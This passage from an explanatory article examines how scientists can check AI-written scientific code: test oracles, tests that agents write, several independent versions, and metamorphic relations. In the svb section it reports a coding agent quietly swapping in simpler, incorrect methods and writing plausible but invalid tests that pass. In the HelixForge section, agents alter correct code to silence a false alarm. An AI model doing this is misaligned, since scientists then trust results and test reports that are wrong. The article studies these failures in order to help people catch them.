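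These tasks are easier than those in SWE-bench Science, where the agent has to both find and correct the fault in software that averages about 80,000 lines. The definition of "right" is also different. Xia and colleagues made sure the original code passed all their tests, so a function is right if it behaves like the paper's own code on those tests. If that code contains a silent error, a correct function could fail.

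### Do stronger models make more of them?

In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?*, Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) examined whether failed programs crash or give wrong numbers. They asked five models to write quantum-computing programs for five kinds of problem, such as finding the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule. They compared each result with a conventional program's and gave the model up to ten attempts to match it within a tolerance. They conclude that as models become more capable, their failures shift from code that doesn't run to code that runs but gives a wrong number.

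GPT-5.2 was the strongest of the five models. On four of the five kinds of problem, its programs failed most often by producing wrong numbers. On the hardest kind, they mostly ran out of time. DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly failed because its replies weren't valid code.

The effect is clearest in the Schwinger model, a problem from particle physics. DeepSeek failed in all 800 attempts, but only about 3 of the failures were wrong numbers. GPT-5.2 failed in 670, and about 478 of those were wrong numbers. Although GPT-5.2 was the better model, it was far more likely to give a scientist a wrong result that looked like an answer.

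This doesn't happen for every problem. On the hydrogen molecule, GPT-5.2 gave about 39 wrong numbers, while Qwen3-Coder-480B, a weaker model, gave about 621. A larger share of a better model's failures may be silent, but it can still produce fewer silent errors if it fails rarely enough. Whether it does seems to depend on how hard the problem is for that model.

Baresi and colleagues also found that the models did about equally well whether or not the feedback included the correct number. They suggest that developers may therefore get correct programs in a few attempts "without relying on an oracle". But even when the model never saw the correct number, the experiment used the conventional program as an oracle to determine whether an attempt had failed and when to stop. A developer without such a program would not know when to stop.

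### Benchmarks need an oracle too

A benchmark can include a problem only if somebody can score the answers. Its designers therefore choose problems that have an oracle, so its results come from the part of science where the oracle problem is least severe.

Baresi and colleagues say openly that they included only cases small enough for conventional programs to solve, because the programs they used for comparison quickly become too slow as a problem grows. But people write quantum programs to solve the larger cases. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and Princeton, takes most of its tasks from real corrections to scientific software. It accepts a correction only if it came with a test that exposes the fault, so a fault that nobody has noticed can't qualify. Xu and colleagues included a fault in SWE-bench Science only if they could reproduce it, and MMSciCode includes only tasks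 with published code that worked.

This can make the benchmark scores too high. But Xu and colleagues also left out repairs that were too easy and designed hidden tests to catch shortcuts, so an agent may well do better on everyday scientific code than on their tasks. Nobody can say which effect is larger.

Programs written without an oracle probably still contain more undetected errors, because agents use oracles to correct their mistakes. For the simplest physics problem in the study by Baresi and colleagues, a model of magnetism, the five models wrote a correct program on the first attempt 29.5% of the time on average. With up to ten attempts, checked against the conventional program, they succeeded 88% of the time. Some of that improvement would be possible without an oracle, since a crash is obvious without one. But when a program ran and gave a wrong number, the models tried again only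 because the comparison had failed.

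## Can the AI write its own tests?

Coding agents write many tests, often without being asked to. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 81.5% of agents' changes to existing software also changed a test file, although this earned no credit on the benchmark. A test needs an input and an expected output. Inputs are easy to produce, but the agent also needs a source for the expected output, which is the test oracle.

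### Where the expected output comes from

Suppose an agent has written the epidemic program with its stray 0.9 and now tests the line that calculates new infections. It chooses b = 0.3, with 900 susceptible and 100 infected people in a population of 1,000. The equation gives 0.3 × 900 × 100 / 1,000 = 27 new infections per day, but the program gives 24.3.

The agent can take the expected output from the code, either by running it or by reading the line and doing the arithmetic. It then writes 24.3 into the test, and the test passes. If somebody later removes the 0.9, the test fails.

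A written requirement is a better source for the expected output. If the epidemiologist's instructions contain the equation, the expected output is 27 and the test exposes the fault. If the epidemiologist asks only for a standard epidemic model with realistic contact rates, the agent could defend either number.

The agent can also rely on what its language model learned in training. The simple epidemic model is in many textbooks, so the language model may well have learned that b/g = 3 leads to a final share of 94%. But for the full model with age groups, schools and travel, the agent has to calculate the answer, which usually means writing and running more code.

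An agent that has just written a program can use all three sources, but they are not independent. If it misread the requirement when writing the code, it may misread it again when writing the test.

### Tests that record what the program does

Programmers had tools that wrote tests automatically long before language models. EvoSuite, a well-known one for Java, runs the program and records its output as the expected output. Such a test can only show that the program's output has changed, because it uses the current version's output as the correct answer.

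Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested whether language models do better. They took code from 24 Java projects, inserted small faults into some of it, and paired both versions with correct and incorrect expected outputs. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, had to judge whether the expected outputs were right. In a second task, the models wrote the expected outputs themselves. The models mostly captured what the code did rather than what it was supposed to do, and in some cases fewer than half of their answers were right. They did better when the developers had chosen descriptive names for tests and variables. Konstantinou and colleagues concluded that a person needs to inspect every expected output a model suggests.

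Those models are old now, but the problem has persisted. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compares tests that models wrote from faulty code with tests they wrote from the corrected code. A useful test fails on the faulty version and passes on the corrected one. On average, only 2.98% of the tests written from faulty code did this. Many of the others were presumably harmless, since a test of an unrelated part passes on both versions. But models that saw faulty code wrote substantially more tests that passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, like the test with 24.3. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tended to write more of these.

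Developers often judge tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they execute. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expected output does well on both measures, because it runs the faulty code and its expected output matches what that code produces.

### Can a model work out the right answer?

Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, tested models under more favourable conditions. They chose 36 real faults from open-source Java projects, each with a test that developers had written to expose it. They removed the expected outcome from each test and asked a model to supply a new one. They showed the model the rest of the test and, in some runs, the faulty code, without telling it that the code was faulty. The models were StarCoder, a code model, and the July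 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini.

The models did best when they could see the whole class, which is the unit of Java code that contains the fault. The averages that Bodicoat and colleagues report for those runs imply the following breakdown:

| What the model's test did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code | 54% |
| Failed on both | 17% |
| Passed on the faulty code | 5% |
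| Did not compile, so nobody could run it | 24% |

The models rarely accepted the faulty behaviour here, which seems to contradict the earlier findings. But the researchers had given them an input known to expose the fault, in a test a developer had designed for that purpose. An agent that tests its own program has to find such an input first. The 17% are also a concern, because these tests would have sent someone looking for a fault in correct code. The best combination, GPT-4o-mini with the whole class and three example tests, gave a useful test in 74% of attempts.

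Results were worse for faults that language models had made. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs that triggered the faults and a written description of the intended behaviour, but their tests still found at most about 30% of the faults. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but this one is closer to an agent testing its own code.

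Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested whether models can write oracles without seeing the code. For each of ten faults in a Java library that handles text, numbers and dates, they looked at how developers had corrected the fault, described the correct behaviour in plain English, and wrote their own oracle. Five models then wrote oracles from the descriptions alone. DeepSeek-V3 did best, agreeing with the researchers' oracle on 88.9% of test cases and with the program on 85.9%. Mistral-7B did worst, with 66.2% and 64.4%. Four of the five models agreed more often with the researchers' oracle than with the program, as we would expect if they were following the description.

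Every model did badly on the study's hardest case, a rule for choosing a number format by counting decimal digits. Ten faults are too few to show that numerical rules are harder in general, and Ma and Eisty call the study a pilot. The researchers also wrote each description after seeing the correction, so they knew which behaviour it had to cover. In a real project, a scientist who writes instructions before anyone has found a fault may not mention the detail that later matters.

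*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict the output for a given input from a description of the problem. On 442 tasks like those set in programming competitions, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo gave the right output 65.8% of the time when asked directly. The paper's method raised this to 81.1%. It has the model write and run programs, and also outline programs and work through them in words, then takes a vote among the results.

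On a smaller set of 76 tasks, running the model's program gave the right output every time when the program was correct, but only 39.4% of the time when it wasn't. Expected outputs obtained from generated code are therefore least reliable when the task is hard for the model to program, which is also when its program most needs testing. Having the model work through an outline in words avoids some coding mistakes, but it is hardly practical for an epidemic simulation that repeats its calculations for hundreds of districts and days.

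### Does this apply to scientific code?

None of these experiments used scientific software, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often an agent would get the expected output of an epidemic program right. The intended behaviour of ordinary software is often easier to guess. In one of the faults that Bodicoat and colleagues used, a program copied a list of permitted web-page elements, but changing the original list also changed the copy. Anyone who knows what "copy" means can say what should have happened. The function name `final_share` is equally clear, but nobody can tell from it whether the answer is 94% or 92%. The agent often has to choose a tolerance for a scientific test as well.

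Requirements for scientific software often include equations, which are more precise than a description in plain English. An agent with the equation for new infections can calculate the 27 without looking at the code, so individual steps of a scientific program may be easier to test than some of the rules in Ma and Eisty's library.

Tests derived from code miss faults for the same reason in any program, scientific or not. If the expected output comes from the faulty line, the test will pass despite the fault.

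### svb: tests that passed

The OpenAI report by Li and colleagues contains some direct evidence from scientific software. James Ferguson built svb, the data-compression library mentioned earlier, with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The library compresses the signal from nanopore sequencers, which read DNA by measuring an electric current as a strand passes through a tiny hole. The agent kept replacing the methods he had asked for with simpler, incorrect ones. It also wrote tests that looked plausible and passed but were not valid. Ferguson found the bad methods because he read the code after every round of changes.

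He doesn't describe the invalid tests, but one could arise as follows. An obvious test for a compression program is to compress some numbers, decompress them, and check that they are unchanged. Suppose the signal is 100, 103, 101. The program keeps the first value and replaces the others with differences, giving 100, +3 and −2. It then converts negative numbers to positive ones, because small positive numbers take up less space. The usual rule turns a positive number n into 2n and a negative number −n into 2n − 1, so the program should store 200, 6 and 3.

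Suppose the agent mixes up the two halves of the rule and stores 199, 5 and 4. If it makes the same mistake in the decompression code, the numbers come back as 100, 103 and 101, and the test passes. But any other program that opens the file will read −100, −103 and −101. This is a shared error, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. Decompressing a file written by an existing program would reveal it, and Ferguson also checked svb against such files.

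Ferguson could catch the invalid methods because he knew how the compression should work and could read the Rust code. An epidemiologist who can't read the code would have seen only that the tests passed.

### How much does a passed test show?

A passed test is good evidence only if a faulty program would probably have failed it. Suppose 70 of 100 programs are correct, and correct programs always pass. If a faulty program passes 10% of the time, 3 of the 30 faulty programs pass. Of the 73 programs that pass, 70 are correct, so a pass raises confidence that a program is correct from 70% to about 96%.

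Now suppose the agent wrote the test with the same misunderstanding that led to the fault, so a faulty program passes 80% of the time. Then 24 of the 30 faulty programs pass along with the 70 right ones, and confidence rises only to 70/94, or about 74%. In general, if p is the probability that the program is right and q the probability that a faulty one passes, then

P(right | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

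These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured q for scientific programs that agents test themselves. The formula still shows why the number of tests can be misleading. If a faulty program had an independent 80% chance of passing each of ten tests, it would pass all ten only about 11% of the time, and confidence would again reach about 96%. But if all ten tests repeat the same misunderstanding, a program that passes the first will also pass the other nine, and confidence stays at 74%.

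### HelixForge: a test that was wrong

The calculation's assumption that correct programs always pass doesn't always hold either. HelixForge, a program MinosAI built with GPT-5.5 Pro and Codex, inserts mutations into real DNA data. DNA has two strands, and sequencing machines read fragments of both, so a mutation should normally appear about equally often in reads from each strand. An early version of the check for this balance raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the reads. The agents responded by changing HelixForge's code, which was not at fault.

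MinosAI doesn't explain exactly what went wrong with the sampling, but the sample may have been too small. If a mutation appears in 60 reads, each equally likely to come from either strand, a split of 50 to 10 or worse happens by chance less than once in a million. If the check uses only 6 of those reads, a split of 5 to 1 or worse happens about 22% of the time, so a check that treats this as a fault would reject more than a fifth of correctly inserted mutations. An agent could stop the alarms by forcing the strands to alternate, but that would make the data less realistic.

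Suppose the check in the earlier calculation is itself faulty and also fails 10% of correct programs, while faulty programs still pass 80% of the time. Then 7 of the 70 correct programs and 6 of the 30 faulty ones fail. In more than half of these failures, an agent would try to fix a program that was already correct.

The HelixForge team concluded that someone has to decide whether a failed test was caused by a fault in the program or in the test. Li and colleagues recommend that a person review the tests as well as the code, since agents often help to write both. Such a review is hard for a scientist who was relying on the tests to avoid reading the code.

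### What AI-written tests do well

AI-written tests are most useful when the expected output is easy to obtain. An agent looking for crashes can try strange inputs, such as an empty district or a population of zero, much faster than a person can. Developers can also make a program report some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. HelixForge at first mishandled overlapping mutations, producing genomes that were wrong but looked plausible. The team then required the program to stop with a clear error whenever it couldn't insert a mutation safely, and that behavior is easy to test.

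Tests that record current behaviour are also useful once somebody has reason to trust that behaviour. For HI.SIM, the DNA simulator in the same report, the agent built its own checks with almost no human help. This was reasonable because the agent was only trying to make the program faster, so the old program supplied the expected output.

Researchers often measure how well tests detect changes by inserting small artificial faults into the code and counting how many make a test fail. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the tests agents added caught 68.1% of 1,962 such faults. The existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark tests used to judge the agents' work caught 77.1%. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75.2%, Cursor's 64.7%, Codex's 54.6% and people's 56.6%. By this measure, agents' tests are about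 as good as developers' tests.

But a test can score well on this measure even when the result it expects is wrong. If a researcher inserts an artificial "fault" by changing the 0.9 to 1, the program gives 27 new infections and the test that expects 24.3 fails. The researcher counts the fault as caught, even though the change corrected the program. A high score shows that the tests fail when the code changes, but not that the original code was right.

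Agents also tend to neglect outdated tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Shang and colleagues, who found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the program's new behaviour. Because these tests don't fail, an agent that works by responding to failures has no reason to look at them.

### If a scientist reads only the tests

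Tests are usually easier to read than the program, so a scientist might decide to read only the tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests*, though, Claude's tests ran to about 4,100 lines, which would take about 20 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. The epidemiologist could save time by asking for a table of inputs and expected outputs for the scientific parts of the program, and having a colleague confirm that the tests use those numbers.

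The most important thing to check is where each expected output came from. The epidemiologist should be able to derive the 27 from the equation. If the test expects 24.3 only because the program printed it, the test can detect later changes but cannot show that the program is correct.

The inputs matter too. Suppose there are 1,000 children, of whom 800 are susceptible and 100 infected, and that one adult in ten is infected. Children catch the disease from other children at a rate of 0.4 and from adults at 0.1, while adults catch it from children at 0.2. The number of children infected per day should be

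800 × (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 40

With the contact table swapped, the program uses 0.2 instead of 0.1 for infections from adults and gives 48, so it fails the test. But if the agent had chosen the same rate for both directions, the program would pass despite the swap.

The epidemiologist also needs to know whether a test runs the real code. Programmers often use a "mock", a stand-in that returns a fixed answer in place of part of the program. A test that uses a mock for the contact table won't catch an error in how the program loads the real table. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that agents added mocks in 36% of their test changes, compared with 26% for others.

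Finally, somebody should check that the tests can fail. Barnes recommends deliberately breaking the code, for example by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and confirming that at least one test fails. Barnes considers this especially important when the same agent writes both the code and the tests. The epidemiologist could ask for a version with the contact table swapped and check that the result changes from 40 to 48, or from 48 to 40 if the table was already wrong.

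All of this works for parts of the program that are small enough to calculate by hand. For the final share of the population infected in the full model, neither the agent nor the epidemiologist has an expected output to put in the test.

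## Can several AI-written versions check one another?

The epidemiologist could ask a second agent to write the whole program again from the same equations, then check whether both programs predict the same final share. The second program would be a pseudo-oracle. Scientists could rarely afford one when it meant paying somebody to write the program a second time, but coding agents have removed most of that cost.

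Comparing separately written programs works best if they fail independently. If two programs each give a wrong answer on 1% of inputs and their failures are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 0.01% of inputs. The epidemiologist would usually notice even those errors, because two unrelated faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. But a comparison will miss many more errors if the two programs tend to contain the same mistakes.

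### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two American universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification and wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar readings, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students took about 48 hours on average, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

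Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They used another program, already tested several million times, as the reference. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs, eight did. The paper's statistical test implies that independent failures would have coincided on only about 126 inputs.

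About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180.

Programs written by people who never talk to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, credit this explanation to Eckhardt and Lee. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and a program has a 10% chance of failing on each of those but never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1%. If two such programs fail independently on the hard inputs, both fail on 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of all inputs. That is ten times the 0.01% we would expect if their failures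 were independent across all inputs.

Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment covered one problem and concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Almeida and colleagues also cite later work by Cai and colleagues, in which better training and a stable specification led to far fewer joint failures.

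### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Together the agents ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and wrote one program per model in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

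That is less than four times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986, but it doesn't show that agents' failures are less related than students'. One of the 48 programs failed 10,469 times, which alone raises the expected number of coincidences. If failures were independent, the 13 Pascal programs would have had about three joint failures, but they had 419. The Python and Rust programs also had 419 each, so the inputs are presumably the same.

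Most of the failures involved two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has radius 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but this one looks like a plain mathematical error, which clearer instructions might not have prevented.

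Still, a second program would often have exposed the fault in the first. Ron and colleagues' counts imply that 777 pairs of programs contained at least one faulty program. In 656 of these pairs (84%), some inputs made only one of the two programs fail, so comparing their outputs would have shown a disagreement. In the other 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, probably with the same wrong answers.

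But exposing those faults could take many inputs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a two-in-three chance of passing 1,000 random tests. This hardly matters if the program runs in milliseconds, but an epidemiologist whose simulation takes an hour cannot run it a million times.

Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they consider strong evidence for using several versions. But more than half of the 387 comes from the one very bad program, which two better ones can outvote. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, so voting helped much less against the mistake that many of them shared.

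### What a disagreement proves

A disagreement can reveal an error even if nobody knows the right answer. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) use this idea to define a measure they call incoherence. For a given task, incoherence is the probability that two programs written separately by the same model give different outputs on a random input. The error rate is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output on a random input.

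If each input has only one correct output, two programs that give different outputs cannot both be right. Every disagreement therefore involves at least one wrong output, and

P(outputs differ) ≤ P(first is wrong) + P(second is wrong) = 2 × error rate

So the error rate is at least half the incoherence. If the programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the error rate is at least 15%. The error rate is an average over all the programs the model might write, so with two particular programs, one could always be right and the other wrong on 30% of inputs.

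The versions can all agree and still be wrong. If every version of the epidemic program contains the stray 0.9, they all print 92% and the incoherence is zero, so the epidemiologist learns from the bound only that the error rate is at least zero.

Valentin and colleagues tried the measure on 590 short Python tasks from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, using 16 models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs. When a model produced any wrong output for a task, its programs disagreed at least once in 69% of cases on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. These are percentages of tasks, although according to the abstract the method identifies about two-thirds of incorrect programs. A disagreement also doesn't show which of the ten programs are wrong, and the wrong ones could be the majority.

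Few scientists would ask for ten versions of a large program. With only two, GPT-4o's detection rate was 40% on MBPP and 33% on HumanEval. With 50, it was just over 80% on both. Making GPT-4o's choices more random also raised the rate, from 54% to 81% on MBPP. This suggests that variety among the programs helps, although the randomness may have caused some of the additional faults detected.

When the ten programs agreed on everything, the average error rate fell from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval. Agreement is therefore some evidence of correctness, but 19% is still a high error rate. Part of it may come from ambiguous task descriptions or mistakes in the benchmarks' own solutions, which Valentin and colleagues mention as possible problems.

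### Two correct programs can disagree

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never raises a false alarm, but this requires exactly one correct output. Numerical programs often break that assumption. One correct epidemic program may use hourly time steps while another uses a more accurate method with daily steps, and their results will differ in the later digits. If the epidemiologist requires every digit to match, the two programs could disagree on every input. The bound would then imply an error rate of at least 50%, although neither is faulty.

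A tolerance solves this problem. Suppose the epidemiologist accepts any result within t of the true value. Two acceptable results can differ by up to 2t, because they can lie on opposite sides of the true value. Only a difference greater than 2t proves that at least one result is unacceptable, so the bound holds if we count only those differences as disagreements.

With a tolerance of one percentage point, 93.2% and 94.9% are both acceptable answers for the simple epidemic, although they are 1.7 points apart. Two acceptable answers can differ by at most two points. The program with the stray 0.9 differs from an accurate one by about 2.5 points, so the comparison shows that at least one of the two answers is outside the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, the same difference would not reveal an error, because two acceptable answers could be up to three points apart.

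Knight and Leveson also had to allow for rounding, since it alone had made some programs appear to fail in an earlier experiment with the same problem. They gave their 27 students a function that treats nearly equal numbers as equal and required them to use it for all such comparisons. Four students used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The cosines of 1 and 2 degrees are 0.9998 and 0.9994, so the function can treat them as equal even though one angle is twice the other.

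The agents ran into a similar difficulty 40 years later. Some programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote calculated an angle with a different formula from the reference program's, although the two are mathematically equivalent. Close to the cut-off, the tolerance made the two formulas give opposite answers. Ron and colleagues counted these disagreements as failures, although they acknowledge that the specification doesn't settle which formula to use.

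Some simulations, such as the Community Land Model, also magnify tiny rounding differences. The results of two correct versions may then diverge too much for a day-by-day comparison to be useful. Scientists can compare long-term averages instead, but averages can agree while something else is wrong, as with the bayesm samplers.

Programs can also agree because they use the same unsuitable method. If two agents choose weekly time steps for the epidemic program, both programs will give about 99%.

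### Does it help to use a second company's model?

A model from another company probably makes somewhat different mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the largest systems of the time. They had the programs vote in groups of five and compared the improvement with what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

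| How the five programs differed | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| At least two languages | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 42% |
| At least two styles of prompt | 44% |

Changing the model made by far the biggest difference, while rewording the request made almost none. Groups that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible improvement, but voting made the results worse with one pair of weaker models. No combination was more reliable than the best single model.

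Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs shared the same misunderstanding. Shared misunderstandings are a problem for voting, but less of one for a scientist who wants to know whether something is wrong, because programs with the same misunderstanding can still give different results.

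Almeida and colleagues measured how often both programs in a pair fail, which is closer to what that scientist needs. They used three short contest problems, with programs from 14 models and older ones written by people. In one problem, among programs that fail on about one input in 100,000, a pair of AI-written programs failed together about 119 times less often than a single program failed. The figure was 212 for a pair of human-written programs and 407 for a mixed pair. If failures were independent, it would have been 100,000.

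Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program did better in almost all comparisons, so a colleague's old program may be a better check than a second agent's new one. The exact ratios are less trustworthy because the failure rates are so low that a single remaining fault can largely determine them.

It is less clear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Both results may be right, since the studies used different models and the first result comes largely from multiple-choice questions, the second from code.

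Outside programming, AI models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of people. These figures probably overstate the problem for scientific code. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, but a faulty simulation can print almost any number, so two programs with different faults will rarely match by chance.

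An invented example shows how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose two agents each write a faulty program 20% of the time. When one agent's program is faulty, the other's contains the same mistake half the time and is otherwise correct. Both programs are then right in 70% of cases, share a mistake in 10%, and disagree in 20%. Agreement therefore raises confidence that a program is right from 80% to 70/80, or 87.5%. If the agents shared only a tenth of their mistakes, agreement would raise it to about 97%.

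None of these studies used scientific programs, so we don't know which of the two figures is more realistic. A second company's model still seems worth using, since it costs little more than running the first one again. The second agent should not see the first one's code, because it may copy a mistake. Both agents will still depend on the same instructions, so if the epidemiologist writes down the wrong recovery rate, both will use it.

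### Reviewers and readable copies

A second model can review the first model's code instead of writing its own version, and the two can take turns as author and reviewer. This takes less work, but a reviewer that starts from the author's code may accept the author's interpretation of the equations, so it is safer for a person to choose an acceptance test that doesn't depend on either model's judgment.

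MHCflurry, one of the projects that Li and colleagues collected, had such a test. The program predicts which protein fragments a cell is likely to present to the immune system. Alex Rubinsteyn, Sergey Feldman and Timothy O'Donnell used agents to replace TensorFlow, the ageing neural-network library it relied on, with the newer PyTorch. This changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. The trained networks stayed the same, so the new code had to load the same stored numbers and make the same predictions. Its predictions all matched the old ones within small tolerances.

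A test like this can catch mistakes that two models both overlook. Some neural networks rescale their data by dividing by a measure of its spread, and they add a small number to avoid dividing by zero. By default, that number is 0.001 in TensorFlow's Keras interface and 0.00001 in PyTorch. An agent translating the code line by line could easily leave the new framework's default in place, and a reviewer could easily approve it, but some predictions would change. This test isn't available for a new program like the epidemiologist's, which has no old predictions to compare with.

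They could instead ask for a second version that a person can check. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a post by Erick Matsen, a computational biologist at that cancer research centre, recommends writing part of a model in a "horribly slow but obviously correct way" and using its output to test the fast version. For the epidemic program, the slow version could calculate new infections in group i like this:

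```
total = 0
for j in groups:
    total = total + b[i][j] * I[j] / N[j]
new_infections[i] = S[i] * total
```

An epidemiologist can compare this with the equation term by term. The fast version might do the same calculation for all groups at once:

`new_infections = S * (b.T @ (I / N))`

The `.T` wrongly swaps the rows and columns of the contact table, an error that is easy to overlook. With the children and adults from the earlier hand calculation, the slow version gives 40 new infections among children and the fast version gives 48. If the fast version is in Rust and the epidemiologist knows only Python, the slow version can still be in Python.

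Checking a fast program against a slow version catches shared errors better than checking it against a second fast program, because a person has compared the slow version with the equations. An agent can write the slow version, provided that a person reads it. The slow version should also stop with an error when a value is missing. Fred Hutch's post warns that Claude tends to write code that fills gaps with default values and carries on, which is often sensible for a website but can hide a fault in a scientific program. If one district's population is missing, two agents could both write code that substitutes the average, and the matching results would hide the gap.

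The slow version may take too long to simulate 400 districts for a year. For large programs that process data in many steps, Matsen suggests writing a readable version for a small subset of the data and checking that the full program gives the same results on that subset. The epidemiologist might use five districts and 30 days. If immunity lasts six months, that run would never reach the code that makes immunity fade, so they would also need a short run that starts with people about to lose their immunity.

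## Can known properties of the answer replace the answer?

The epidemiologist doesn't know what share of the population the full model should predict will catch the disease, and a slow, readable version covers only a few districts and days. But they do know some properties the answer must have. For example, if the same epidemic strikes a country with twice as many people in every group, twice as many people should catch the disease. The epidemiologist can test this by running the program twice, without knowing either total in advance.

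A metamorphic relation is a rule that links a program's outputs for related inputs. A standard example is sin(π − x) = sin x. Few people know the sine of 1.234, but a program that calculates sines must give the same number for π − 1.234, which is about 1.908. If it gives 0.9438 for one and 0.9312 for the other, at least one of them is wrong. If the two agree, both could still be wrong, because a program that multiplied every sine by 0.9 would also pass.

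Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the method after noticing that testers rarely look again at a test the program has passed. They suggested using each passed test to construct the next one. One of their examples is a faulty program that solves simultaneous equations:

x + 2y + 3z = 1

2x + 2y + 3z = 1

3x + 3y + 3z = 1

The program returns x = 0, y = 0, z = 1/3, which is correct, as substitution confirms. The order of the equations can't affect the solution, but when the tester swaps the last two, the program reports that there is no solution. The fault is in how the program chooses which equation to work with next, and it happened not to affect the result for the original order.

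The tester only has to run the program and change its inputs, so the method suits a program that the scientist can't read. It also works on the full model at full size, as long as the scientist has enough computing time for the extra runs.

### Three relations and three faults

The equations of the simple epidemic model imply several relations, including these:

- **Conservation:** S + I + R stays constant, because everyone who leaves one group enters another. (This concerns a single run, so strictly speaking it is an invariant and not a metamorphic relation.)
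- **Scaling:** Multiplying the initial S, I and R by k multiplies every later number by k. The infection term becomes b(kS)(kI)/(kN), which is k times bSI/N.
- **Timing:** Doubling both b and g halves the time to the peak. Every rate of change doubles, so the epidemic takes the same course at twice the speed.

Suppose the programmer forgets to divide by N, so the program calculates new infections as bSI. If the program counts people in thousands and the epidemiologist tests it on a town of 1,000, N is 1 and the omission makes no difference. The program gives the correct 94%, and S + I + R stays constant. But for a town of 2,000 with twice as many initial cases, it predicts about 1,995 infections, while the scaling relation requires about 1,880.

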